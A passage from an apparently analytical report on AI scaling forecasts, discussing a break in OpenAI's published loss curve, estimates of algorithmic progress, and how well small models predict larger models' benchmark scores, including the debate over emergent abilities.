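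A third possibility is that AI systems are now speeding up the research. This possibility matters most for forecasts, because faster research could produce better AI systems that speed up research further. It is especially plausible for pretraining. According to Patel and Han, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in training data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by training small models on different data and keeping whatever worked. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking personally, thinks that better compute efficiency makes up a very large part of the speed-up in AI research.

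Anthropic's researchers also have powerful AI tools, but Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's. If AI-assisted research were the main cause, the two curves would probably bend by similar amounts. A backlog at OpenAI explains the difference more easily. If a backlog makes this pattern twice as likely as AI assistance does, someone who began with even odds would favour the backlog by two to one, leaving AI assistance a one-in-three chance. Both could also have contributed, since AI tools might have helped OpenAI clear its backlog.

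The last explanation is the measurement artefact that Toby Ord suspects. One could arise in several ways:

- **The tokenizer.** OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi passes on the concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the newer tokens are 5% longer. A loss of 0.90 per new token would then equal about 0.86 per old token, which would hide two years of improvement at the old rate. This could make the early part of the chart look too flat. It couldn't produce a sudden fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.
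- **The test set.** The held-out data is limited, but all the models faced the same text, so an unusually hard sample would raise every score and largely cancel out of the trend. A worse problem would be newer training data that happens to include code very like the test.
- **The mix of training data.** Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the things companies adjust. A model that has read more code will predict code better, even if it predicts everything else no better than before.

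The third of these has had too little attention. Patel and Han refused to compare their own models by loss on a fixed text, because they had trained the models on different data. OpenAI's chart makes that comparison. Ivanov's results for open-weight models are somewhat reassuring, because they hardly changed when the test material was web text instead of code. But those models come from other companies, and the 2026 break is in OpenAI's results.

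Another reason for caution is that, according to Techkoll, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index show no break when the loss does. Three METR researchers proposed on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens to work out an answer. OpenAI's earlier models could have improved in this respect while their loss stood still, which would keep the indices rising steadily. The researchers present this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note, but it's a reasonable one, given how much Kaplan says reinforcement learning added with almost no change in loss. However, the indices would also be smooth if the break in the loss were partly spurious, so they don't help much in choosing between the two explanations.

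### Data that would decide

OpenAI could answer most of these questions with records it must already have:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Delayed work arriving together | Most of the new methods date from 2024 and 2025, and the fall slows once OpenAI has used them up |
| More compute | Old and new models lie on one curve when plotted against training compute |
| AI-assisted research | Most of the new methods came from recent experiments that AI systems ran, and other companies speed up too |
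| Measurement artefact | The break shrinks on prose, on newly written code, or when measured per character |

The most useful single experiment would be for OpenAI to train a few models of different sizes with each of its 2023 and 2026 recipes, at equal compute, and publish both loss curves. The gap between the curves would show how much of the improvement came from better methods and whether that gap widens with scale. The experiment would cost very little compared with a full training run and would reveal no details of the recipes.

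The explanations will also slowly become easier to tell apart. Delayed work can lower the loss only once, so if OpenAI's loss is still falling by 0.156 a year at the end of 2027, delayed work will be a poor explanation, and either compute or AI assistance must be responsible.

But later figures may be less trustworthy than those from 2026. OpenAI published its history before anyone had agreed to limits based on loss. Under such a limit, a company would want its loss to look high. Larsen and colleagues point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If one token in 500 contained a Z, and the model gave each of those tokens a probability of one in a billion, its average loss would rise by about 0.04. That would cancel nearly two years of improvement in loss at the old rate, while hardly changing what the model could do.

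### How fast methods improve

Compute and methods both lower the loss, so forecasting it over time requires an estimate of each. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their compute were typically too high. Kaplan is in a position to know, but gives outsiders no way to check. If he's right, a forecaster who tracks only the size of training runs will miss the main source of capability gains.

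*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has the best-known recent estimate, that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. It combines around 40 benchmarks into one capability score for each of about 200 models, then separates the effect of compute from the effect of the date. Suppose that tenfold more compute adds 0.40 to a model's score, and that the score at constant compute rises by 0.31 a year. A year of better methods is then worth 10^(0.31/0.40), or six times the compute. (These two numbers are invented to show the calculation.)

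The method relies on estimates of how much compute each model used, and Kaplan's remark gives reason to doubt them. Suppose the estimate for a new model is three times too high, while the estimate for an equally capable model from two years earlier is right. The apparent saving of sixfold a year, or 36-fold over the two years, would then really be 108-fold, or more than tenfold a year. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models more than that of old ones, methods have improved faster than they think.

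Other estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach each level of capability. That minimum fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less compute without any new discovery. The objection is strong for forecasts of the best models, but the higher figure is still relevant to how quickly competitors can catch up.

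Patel and Han, at the other end, ran controlled experiments. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. The collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to, in 2019, to carefully filtered scrapes of the whole web. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would, and better model design as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

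| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Small pretraining runs with public methods | 1.9 times |
| Earlier standard figure, quoted by MIRI | 2012–2023 | Mainly pretraining | About 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models up to November 2025 | Benchmark scores of finished models | About 6 times |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training | 16 to 60 times |

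The estimates disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The two highest include gains from post-training, which don't affect training loss. The lowest comes from runs of at most 10^19 operations, about a ten-millionth of the compute of the largest models. Patel and Han suspect that model design matters more at large scale, where many improvements exist to stop training from breaking down. They also think careful filtering may matter less at that scale, since a large model can absorb a lot of poor text without harm. If data has still been the main source of progress, future progress depends heavily on whether AI-written text can replace web pages when companies run out of them, which Patel and Han didn't test.

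For forecasting loss, the relevant estimates of how much methods improve each year range from about twofold to sixfold, and the choice among them doesn't matter very much. Suppose OpenAI's training compute grows fivefold in the year after a model with a loss of 0.76. With a floor of 0.50 and an exponent of 0.18, the next year's loss would be 0.67 if methods improve 1.9-fold and 0.64 if they improve sixfold. With a floor of 0.65, it would be between 0.71 and 0.72. The loss would pass through the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities if the floor is 0.50, but would stop just short of it if the floor is 0.65. If OpenAI instead went back to the slow growth in compute that the flat years imply, the loss would barely change with either floor. Anyone checking a company's forecast of its loss should therefore ask first for its estimate of the floor and its plans for compute, and then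 how quickly it expects its methods to improve.

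## Abilities that could be predicted from smaller models

For some tests, forecasts of loss help predict what a model will be able to do. Researchers have used small models to forecast the scores of much larger ones on school science questions, common-sense puzzles and short coding problems, often to within a few percentage points. Most of these tests are easy by current standards. Forecasts for the long tasks that companies now advertise are at a much earlier stage.

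### From compute to loss to a score

The usual method chains two fitted curves:

1. Train a series of small models with the same design and data as the planned large one.
2. Fit a curve for loss against training compute, as in the previous section.
3. Give the small models the test and fit a second curve, for score against loss. This is usually a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts at the score from random guessing and levels off near 100%.
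4. Read the large model's expected loss off the first curve and put it into the second to get a score.
5. Train the large model, test it and compare.

In the invented example below, the losses come from the curve in the first section. The test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The second curve gives the test score as 25% + 75%/(1 + e^(20(L − 2.15))), where L is the loss.

| Model | Training compute | Loss | Score |
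|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^20 | 2.392 | 25.6% |
| Small | 10^21 | 2.306 | 28.2% |
| Small | 10^22 | 2.229 | 37.8% |
| Large (forecast) | 10^24 | 2.100 | 79.8% |

Someone who looked only at the scores might have expected another 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, for a score of about 57%. The method can therefore predict a gain that would otherwise look sudden.

The prediction is also sensitive to small errors. If the large model's loss were 2.120, less than 1% higher than predicted, its score would be 73%. A slightly gentler curve, with 18 and 2.141 in place of 20 and 2.15, matches the small models' scores to within about half a point but predicts 76% for the large model. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by more than a point, so no one could tell from the small models' scores which curve was right.

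### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It did so shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results from that run.

It then forecast performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI skipped the loss and fitted a power law directly to compute:

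−(average log of the pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that four of the other forecasts were almost as good, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

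This is impressive given how much smaller the other models were, but it does not amount to a forecast of GPT-4's coding score. The prediction left out the problems where a larger model was most likely to do something new. It was also a prediction of the average log pass rate, which can be the same for models with different ordinary averages. A model that passes each of two problems 30% of the time has the same average log pass rate as one that passes the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, but their ordinary averages are 30% and 50%. Even a perfect forecast of OpenAI's measure would therefore not have determined the 67% score the company advertised.

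OpenAI says it registered the HumanEval predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. Its account gives no date and does not name anyone outside the company who held the forecasts, so readers cannot verify this.

OpenAI also conceded that some abilities "remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Earlier models had got worse at Hindsight Neglect as they got larger, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

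### Meta's forecast for Llama 3

Meta used the two-step method to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations for each small model and 3.8 × 10^25 for the large one, which is 3,800 times the most used for any small model. Meta first fitted a straight line relating each model's compute to how badly it predicted the correct answers. It then fitted a sigmoid relating that error to the models' scores. The forecast was only slightly too low.

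The second step also used larger models, though. Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which it had trained on different data. The largest took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations to train (70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text), so Meta had to extrapolate the score curve to only about 45 times that compute. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge, so a forecaster could have guessed, without fitting a curve, that a rival of similar ability would score in the nineties.

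Meta presents the method as a way to predict scores before training starts, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not describe any forecast registered in advance, and its chart covers a single benchmark. The chart is good evidence that the two curves can fit together over a long range, but it only weakly supports the claim that Meta could have predicted the score beforehand.

### Open tests

Academic groups have published tests that outsiders can check, usually by setting aside their largest models and predicting them from the rest. For Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, the second curve was

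error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

where the error is the share of questions a model gets wrong, averaged over 17 tasks, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. They trained 104 models on three collections of web text. Six small models were enough to forecast the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute as all six together. The table gives the size of each miss as a percentage of the true error, so a forecast of 44% wrong answers when the truth was 40% would count as 10%.

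| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 82% |

Averaging explains much of the contrast. If the errors on single tasks were about 15% and independent, the average of 17 would typically be off by about 4%, so the 0.05% error was probably lucky. It rose to 10.6% when Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the six models out of the second fit. A later reanalysis found that many of the single tasks didn't follow smooth curves. An accurate average is still useful for choosing between training recipes, but a safety team can't use it to determine whether a particular ability is about to appear.

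Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted two large models' scores on individual tasks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of 16 smaller models, in four sizes with four amounts of data each, which used about 1% as much compute as the two large models. They based their forecasts on task loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to a test, instead of loss on general text. On four of eight tasks, the forecasts for both large models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. The average error across all eight tasks was about 4 points.

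ARC Challenge had the least accurate forecasts of the eight benchmarks, about 17% too low for both models. Meta had predicted scores on the same benchmark well over a much longer range. Meta's extra models and the nearby score ceiling probably explain much of the difference.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest checking in advance how noisy a task is by measuring how much a small model's results fluctuate near the end of its training. Across ten tasks, the fluctuation in loss had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second curve for the smaller target, but without one task, Winogrande, the correlation falls to about 0.3. The check is sensible and takes little compute, but steady results from a small model don't guarantee a good forecast.

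The results also show why it matters to register the prediction method in advance. For the smaller target model, replacing task loss with the loss on ordinary web text reduced the prediction error on ARC Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4% but raised it on HellaSwag from 1.4% to 4.5%. A company that tried both methods and published the better result for each benchmark would look much more accurate than it could have been beforehand.

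### One step or two

The first step may not be necessary. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to compute at Apple:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. Suppose a model scores 40% with 10^21 operations and 55% with 10^22. The negative logs of these scores are 0.92 and 0.60, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the negative log by about 0.65. At 10^23 operations the negative log should be 0.39, an accuracy of 68%.

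This formula missed by 2 points on average across 12 benchmarks when predicting models trained with up to 6.7 times the compute of those it was fitted to. The worst miss was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, it missed by 1.5 points, while two-step forecasts, which predict the loss and then use it to predict the score, missed by more than 4. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger misses to small errors in the loss that grow when converted to a score. The two-step curves often fitted the small models better but predicted the large ones worse, so a close fit on a company's chart is weak evidence that its forecast will be accurate.

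Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. Their one-step forecasts missed by more than 30 points on average, while their two-step forecasts missed by about 4. But they used a different formula, fitted it to smaller models and predicted much further ahead. Neither method has been shown to be clearly better, so a forecaster can reasonably run both and treat the gap between their predictions as the minimum error range.

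### Predictors trained on past runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 public training runs instead of choosing a formula. It predicted performance on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoid curves fitted to each task. The sigmoids had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers gave them the model's true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

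The network predicts the rest of a training run from its first fifth, including the test scores so far, rather than predicting a large model from small ones. It therefore forecasts across at most a fivefold increase in compute. The early test scores accounted for about 90% of its advantage over the sigmoids. A company could use such a tool to decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but not to tell investors before training starts what a model will do.

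An error of 2 points also means little unless we know how much the scores varied. On MMLU, guessing the average score from past runs was off by 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the sigmoid and 2.0 for the network. On HellaSwag, the same guess was off by 6.6 points and the network by 0.5. Companies that advertise a small forecast error should also have to report the error of a naive guess.

The network also gives error ranges, which most of these methods don't. Its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. In tests by Hu and colleagues, it correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

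### Reinforcement learning and agents

Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than pretraining, at least within a single run. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models and curve-fitting programs predict the rest of 682 training runs from the first fifth of each. A score of 0 meant a forecast was no better than repeating the last value seen, and 1 meant it was perfect. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66, so its errors were about a third as large as those from repeating the last value. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, it scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program scored only 0.13. No method reliably identified the runs that would fail.

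Zhao and colleagues also applied their method to the progress curves of AI agents that do research. It ranked tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still to come, but its predictions for a single agent's run were no better than repeating the last observed value.

Agents' abilities are harder to predict from base models because a base model usually can't operate the tools an agent needs, so it scores about zero on the whole task, however promising it is. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested base models on a single decisive step instead. They replayed finished agents' successful runs on real software problems and ran the tests after every change to the code. The decisive step was the first change that made the tests pass. They then gave a base model everything before that step and measured how much probability it assigned to the successful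 change. They also checked whether it could pick that change out from failed ones, and whether it could write a working change itself.

For ten base models, the researchers compared the results with the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.87 and 0.96 for the three measures when the runs came from a different benchmark. For HumanEval it was −0.39, which is best read as no relation, given that there were only ten models. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, so a customer would learn very little from the same success today about how good a coding agent the next model will make.

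The new measures predict an order, however, and not a score. The finished models also already existed, so this was not a forecast of the future. Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical fine-tuning and compared them with the versions their developers had released:

| Base model | Score after identical fine-tuning | Score of the released version |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28.5% | 38.8% |
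| Nemotron 3 Super | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 61.2% | 69.2% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the scores differ by 7 to 10 points. Someone who knew everything about the base model would still need to predict the post-training.

### What the successful forecasts have in common

The successful predictions relied on averaging over tasks and on small models that already scored above chance. When a small model is only guessing, its score gives no information about where scores will start to rise. Gadre and colleagues chose 17 of 46 tasks, keeping only those on which at least one small model beat chance by 10 points, and Krajewski and colleagues left out individual results less than 5 points above chance. Both rules are reasonable, but they exclude cases in which an ability has yet to appear.

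Whether a test score can be predicted from smaller models can depend on the test's format. Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU scores to within 2 points, but they used an easier version of the test, which checks which answer a model finds most probable when it sees each one separately. Companies usually show the model all four answers and ask for a letter, which models can't do reliably until they have several billion parameters.

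Giving small models hints may extend forecasting to harder tests. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes using hints of eleven strengths so that small models can answer some questions that all of them would otherwise fail. The researchers fit one formula relating scores to compute and hint strength, then set the hints to zero to predict how larger models would score. They chose benchmarks on which some models in a family score zero without hints and others don't, because ordinary methods have the least information to use there. Using a hint well may be a different skill from solving the problem alone, which could make the forecasts wrong.

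The training recipe also has to stay the same. Hu and colleagues found that the sigmoids' errors were about four times as large for model families with different designs and data as for repeat runs of familiar models. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on general web text, scores on code and mathematics fell to about the level of guessing, so a curve from one data mixture would have been useless for the other. The recipe includes post-training. OpenAI could largely ignore it for GPT-4's exam results, because the base and finished models did equally well on multiple-choice questions. Post-training matters much more now, as the three Sonnet models improved at almost constant loss.

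Finally, the open tests that worked best were short extrapolations. The table measures each horizon from the largest single model in the fit.

| Forecast | Target | Compute beyond the largest fitted model | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 single tasks | Up to 6.7 times | 2 points |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tasks | 24 times | 0.05% to 2.9% of the error rate |
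| Bhagia and colleagues | 8 single tasks | About 80 and 200 times | 4 points |
| OpenAI | Log pass rate on selected coding problems | At least 1,000 times | No figure given |
| Meta | ARC Challenge | 3,800 times, or about 45 for the second step | Slightly too low |

A more recent result fits the same pattern. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times as much compute as the largest model used to fit the predictions. Its loss and its score on CORE, an average over 22 language tasks, both matched or slightly beat the predictions. The forecast was precise, but it covered a rather old level of ability, because the researchers chose the model's size to match a version of GPT-3 from 2020.

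The two companies' forecasts extrapolate much further than the academic ones and appear at least as accurate. This may be partly because large companies can tune their small models more carefully. But the companies also chose which results to show, while the academic groups published their misses. The ladder's average error of 4 points is the safer starting point for judging how far off a forecast might be for a single task at about 100 times the compute, with a wider range if the test is noisy.

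Compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a forecast for the next model would usually extrapolate no further than the open tests did. Frequent changes to the recipe (the data, design and post-training) are a bigger obstacle. Companies can partly address this by training small models on the new recipe first, which would give a forecast for the base model. Post-training could still add uncertainty, perhaps 7 to 10 points for a coding agent, judging by NVIDIA's comparison.

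## Abilities that did not follow smooth curves

The successful forecasts were mostly for tests on which small models already beat guessing. A wider set of tests looks much less orderly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had given their models, of which only 17 had counted towards the accurate average. They plotted scores against loss and judged that 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to describe. The other 28 showed five other patterns:

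| Pattern | Tasks | As loss falls, the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 18 | Improves steadily | HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest next event) |
| Trendless | 9 | Shows no clear change | MathQA (mathematical word problems) |
| Noisy | 7 | Improves, with a lot of scatter | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) |
| Nonmonotonic | 6 | Changes direction | CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) |
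| Inverse | 4 | Gets worse | English questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam |
| Breakthrough | 2 | Stays flat, then rises suddenly | PubMedQA (questions about medical research) |

These models were all small, the largest having 6.9 billion parameters, so many of the flat lines probably mean only that the task was too hard. One of the trendless tasks consists of logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and a model of that size can do little more than guess at them. The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of how predictable today's leading models are. Even so, a forecaster looking at nine flat lines can't tell which of them will rise with the next model.

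An irregular curve among small models doesn't rule out a good forecast either. ARC Challenge, the school science test, is one of the six nonmonotonic tasks. But Meta fitted a curve for the same test using larger models and their loss on the correct answers, and that curve stayed accurate up to the largest Llama 3 model.

### Trends that depend on the test material

Researchers compare models with different training data by measuring their loss on the same held-out text, called the validation data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. With C4 as the validation data, both kinds of model got the same HellaSwag score at the same loss. With code in 100 programming languages as the validation data, the C4 models appeared to score much better than the RedPajama models at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the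 RedPajama models looked better than the C4 models when the validation data was C4 and worse when it was code.

Both charts showed the same models and scores. The reversal probably happened because RedPajama includes code, whereas C4's filters removed most of it. C4 models therefore predict code badly, which moves their points towards the high-loss side of the chart. OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' loss on code, so the relation between loss and a given test score might look quite different if they had used prose.

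Small changes to a test can matter as much. Ten of the 46 tasks also appeared in another project, DataDecide, whose models had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 saved versions of those models on C4 to plot both projects on the same axis. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one project and rose smoothly in the other. Gadre and colleagues' software offered fewer answers per question, but the projects also differed in prompt wording, number of worked examples and model design, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

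BoolQ had a noisy upward trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but none in DataDecide's, because DataDecide's models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show. Mistakes can also cause irregular curves. SIQA, a test of social common sense, had one of the noisy curves in Gadre and colleagues' results, and the software behind at least some of their experiments marked wrong answers as correct on this test.

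### Would other observers see the same patterns?

Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, objects that the 39% depends on how charts looked to three people. Lourie and colleagues set no numerical limit on how far the points could fall from a curve. Robertson had OpenAI's o3 classify the 46 charts four times. With a strict definition of "predictable", it classified 3 charts as predictable. In three runs with looser definitions, it classified 23, 24 and 30 as predictable, according to Robertson's table, although the text says 25 to 27. The runs that produced 24 and 30 used identical instructions.

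Despite the paper's title, Robertson recruited no human raters. The experiment shows that one AI model gave inconsistent results across runs, and people might agree with each other more or less than those runs did. The strict run looks erratic because it rejected 17 of the 18 tasks that Lourie and colleagues had called predictable but accepted two of the noisy ones.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Both breakthrough tasks passed in all three looser runs, presumably because an S-shaped curve is regular. Lourie and colleagues counted them as unpredictable because an S-shape is hard to extrapolate. Their rule is better for judging a company's forecast, which is an extrapolation.

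The main finding holds despite the objection, because the same 16 tasks were rejected in all four runs, including every inverse and trendless one. Even by the most generous count, about a third of the tasks have no usable trend. A fair summary is that between 40% and 65% of the tasks scaled predictably, depending on how strict the observer is.

Robertson recommends a numerical rule, such as requiring the curve to explain at least 90% of the variation in scores. This would make the count repeatable, but predicting unseen results is a better test than fitting known ones. Hu and colleagues, who included all three researchers behind the 39% figure, tested their neural network on unseen results. On CommonsenseQA it missed by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for always guessing the average past score. On BoolQ it missed by 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for the same guess, and the best rival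 method did hardly better. CommonsenseQA scores were therefore fairly predictable with the right method, but BoolQ scores mostly weren't.

### From loss to a multiple-choice score

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) looks for the point at which predictability disappears. The researchers tested five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute.

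The scoring takes several steps. The model gives the right answer a probability, out of everything it could write next. The software then ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Finally, it marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share. In this invented example, A is correct and each model has ten times the compute of the one before:

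| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Probability of B | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Probability of C | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Probability of D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.22 | 2.53 | 1.83 |
| A's share of the four options | 40% | 32% | 53% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong | Right |

The loss on the correct answer falls steadily, by about 0.69 each time, but the mark goes from right to wrong and back again because the medium model has also learned to give B a larger share than A. A's share alone doesn't determine the mark. If A has 40%, the model picks it when the other options have 20% each, but not when B has 50%.

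Real questions showed much the same pattern. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute at more than 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, this was true of only about 40%, and scoring answers as simply right or wrong reduced the share further. The other benchmarks showed similar declines.

These ups and downs won't necessarily cancel out over thousands of questions. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score on a question changes only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. Larger models also tend to give more probability to the wrong options along with the right one, by amounts that vary enormously between questions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong answer to each question, but don't know whether these trends would extrapolate well.

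A company can therefore make its forecasts look more accurate by choosing a measure from an early step, such as the log pass rate OpenAI forecast for GPT-4. Anyone checking a benchmark forecast should ask whether it predicts the score the company will later announce.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the ability. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with up to about 10^22 operations scored no better than guessing, but some trained with 30 to 50 times as many scored far higher.

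Today's leading models add three-digit numbers easily and score close to the ceiling on MMLU. But one of the older cases still shows why explanations for a model's failures should be treated with caution. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times the compute.

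Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mainly from harsh scoring. An exact-match rule gives a model no credit for getting four digits of a five-digit answer right. The same thing happens with any task that requires every step to succeed. If a task has ten steps and the model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^10:

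| Success rate per step | Success rate on the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

The per-step success rate rises by 10 points with each model. On a test with 100 such tasks, the first two models would most likely complete none, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly two or three models later.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they used many more test problems, they found that even the smallest models beat chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, more than 92% of the cases that others had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and right-or-wrong multiple choice. They also created sudden jumps in image models by choosing a strict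 enough measure.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual progress, and they found that loss on six emergent tasks improved while the scores were still flat. But they couldn't predict from the loss when the scores would start to rise.

The sudden rise is real for a customer who needs the whole ten-step task done. The smooth per-step success rate helps a forecaster only if someone measured it in advance, and small errors in it compound over ten steps. If a forecaster assumes 90% per step and the true rate is 93%, they will predict a score of 35% when the model will get 48%. The formula also assumes that steps are independent, which real steps aren't, and an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better than the formula suggests.

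### Jumps that remain under gentler scoring

Scoring that gives no partial credit can't explain every jump. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with equal loss got about equal scores, whatever their size. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The exceptions were MMLU and C-Eval, which are similar exams in English and Chinese, and school mathematics problems in both languages. On these, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed steadily. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right answer, which can rise gradually, and found the same threshold.

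Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used it to make jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappear. In Du and colleagues' models, too, the score improved before the threshold, but this didn't mean that the models could answer the questions. On a four-option question, a model that always gives 100% to a randomly chosen option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its probabilities evenly, without getting more answers right. LaMDA's smooth curves may partly reflect the same effect, so a smooth measure is useful to a forecaster only if it tracks the ability in question.

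A loss threshold is easy to use only after a developer has trained models on both sides of it. Losses from different companies aren't comparable, so the 2.2 threshold doesn't apply to other developers' models. The shape of the curve may not apply either, since MMLU is one of the 18 tasks that Lourie and colleagues called predictable.

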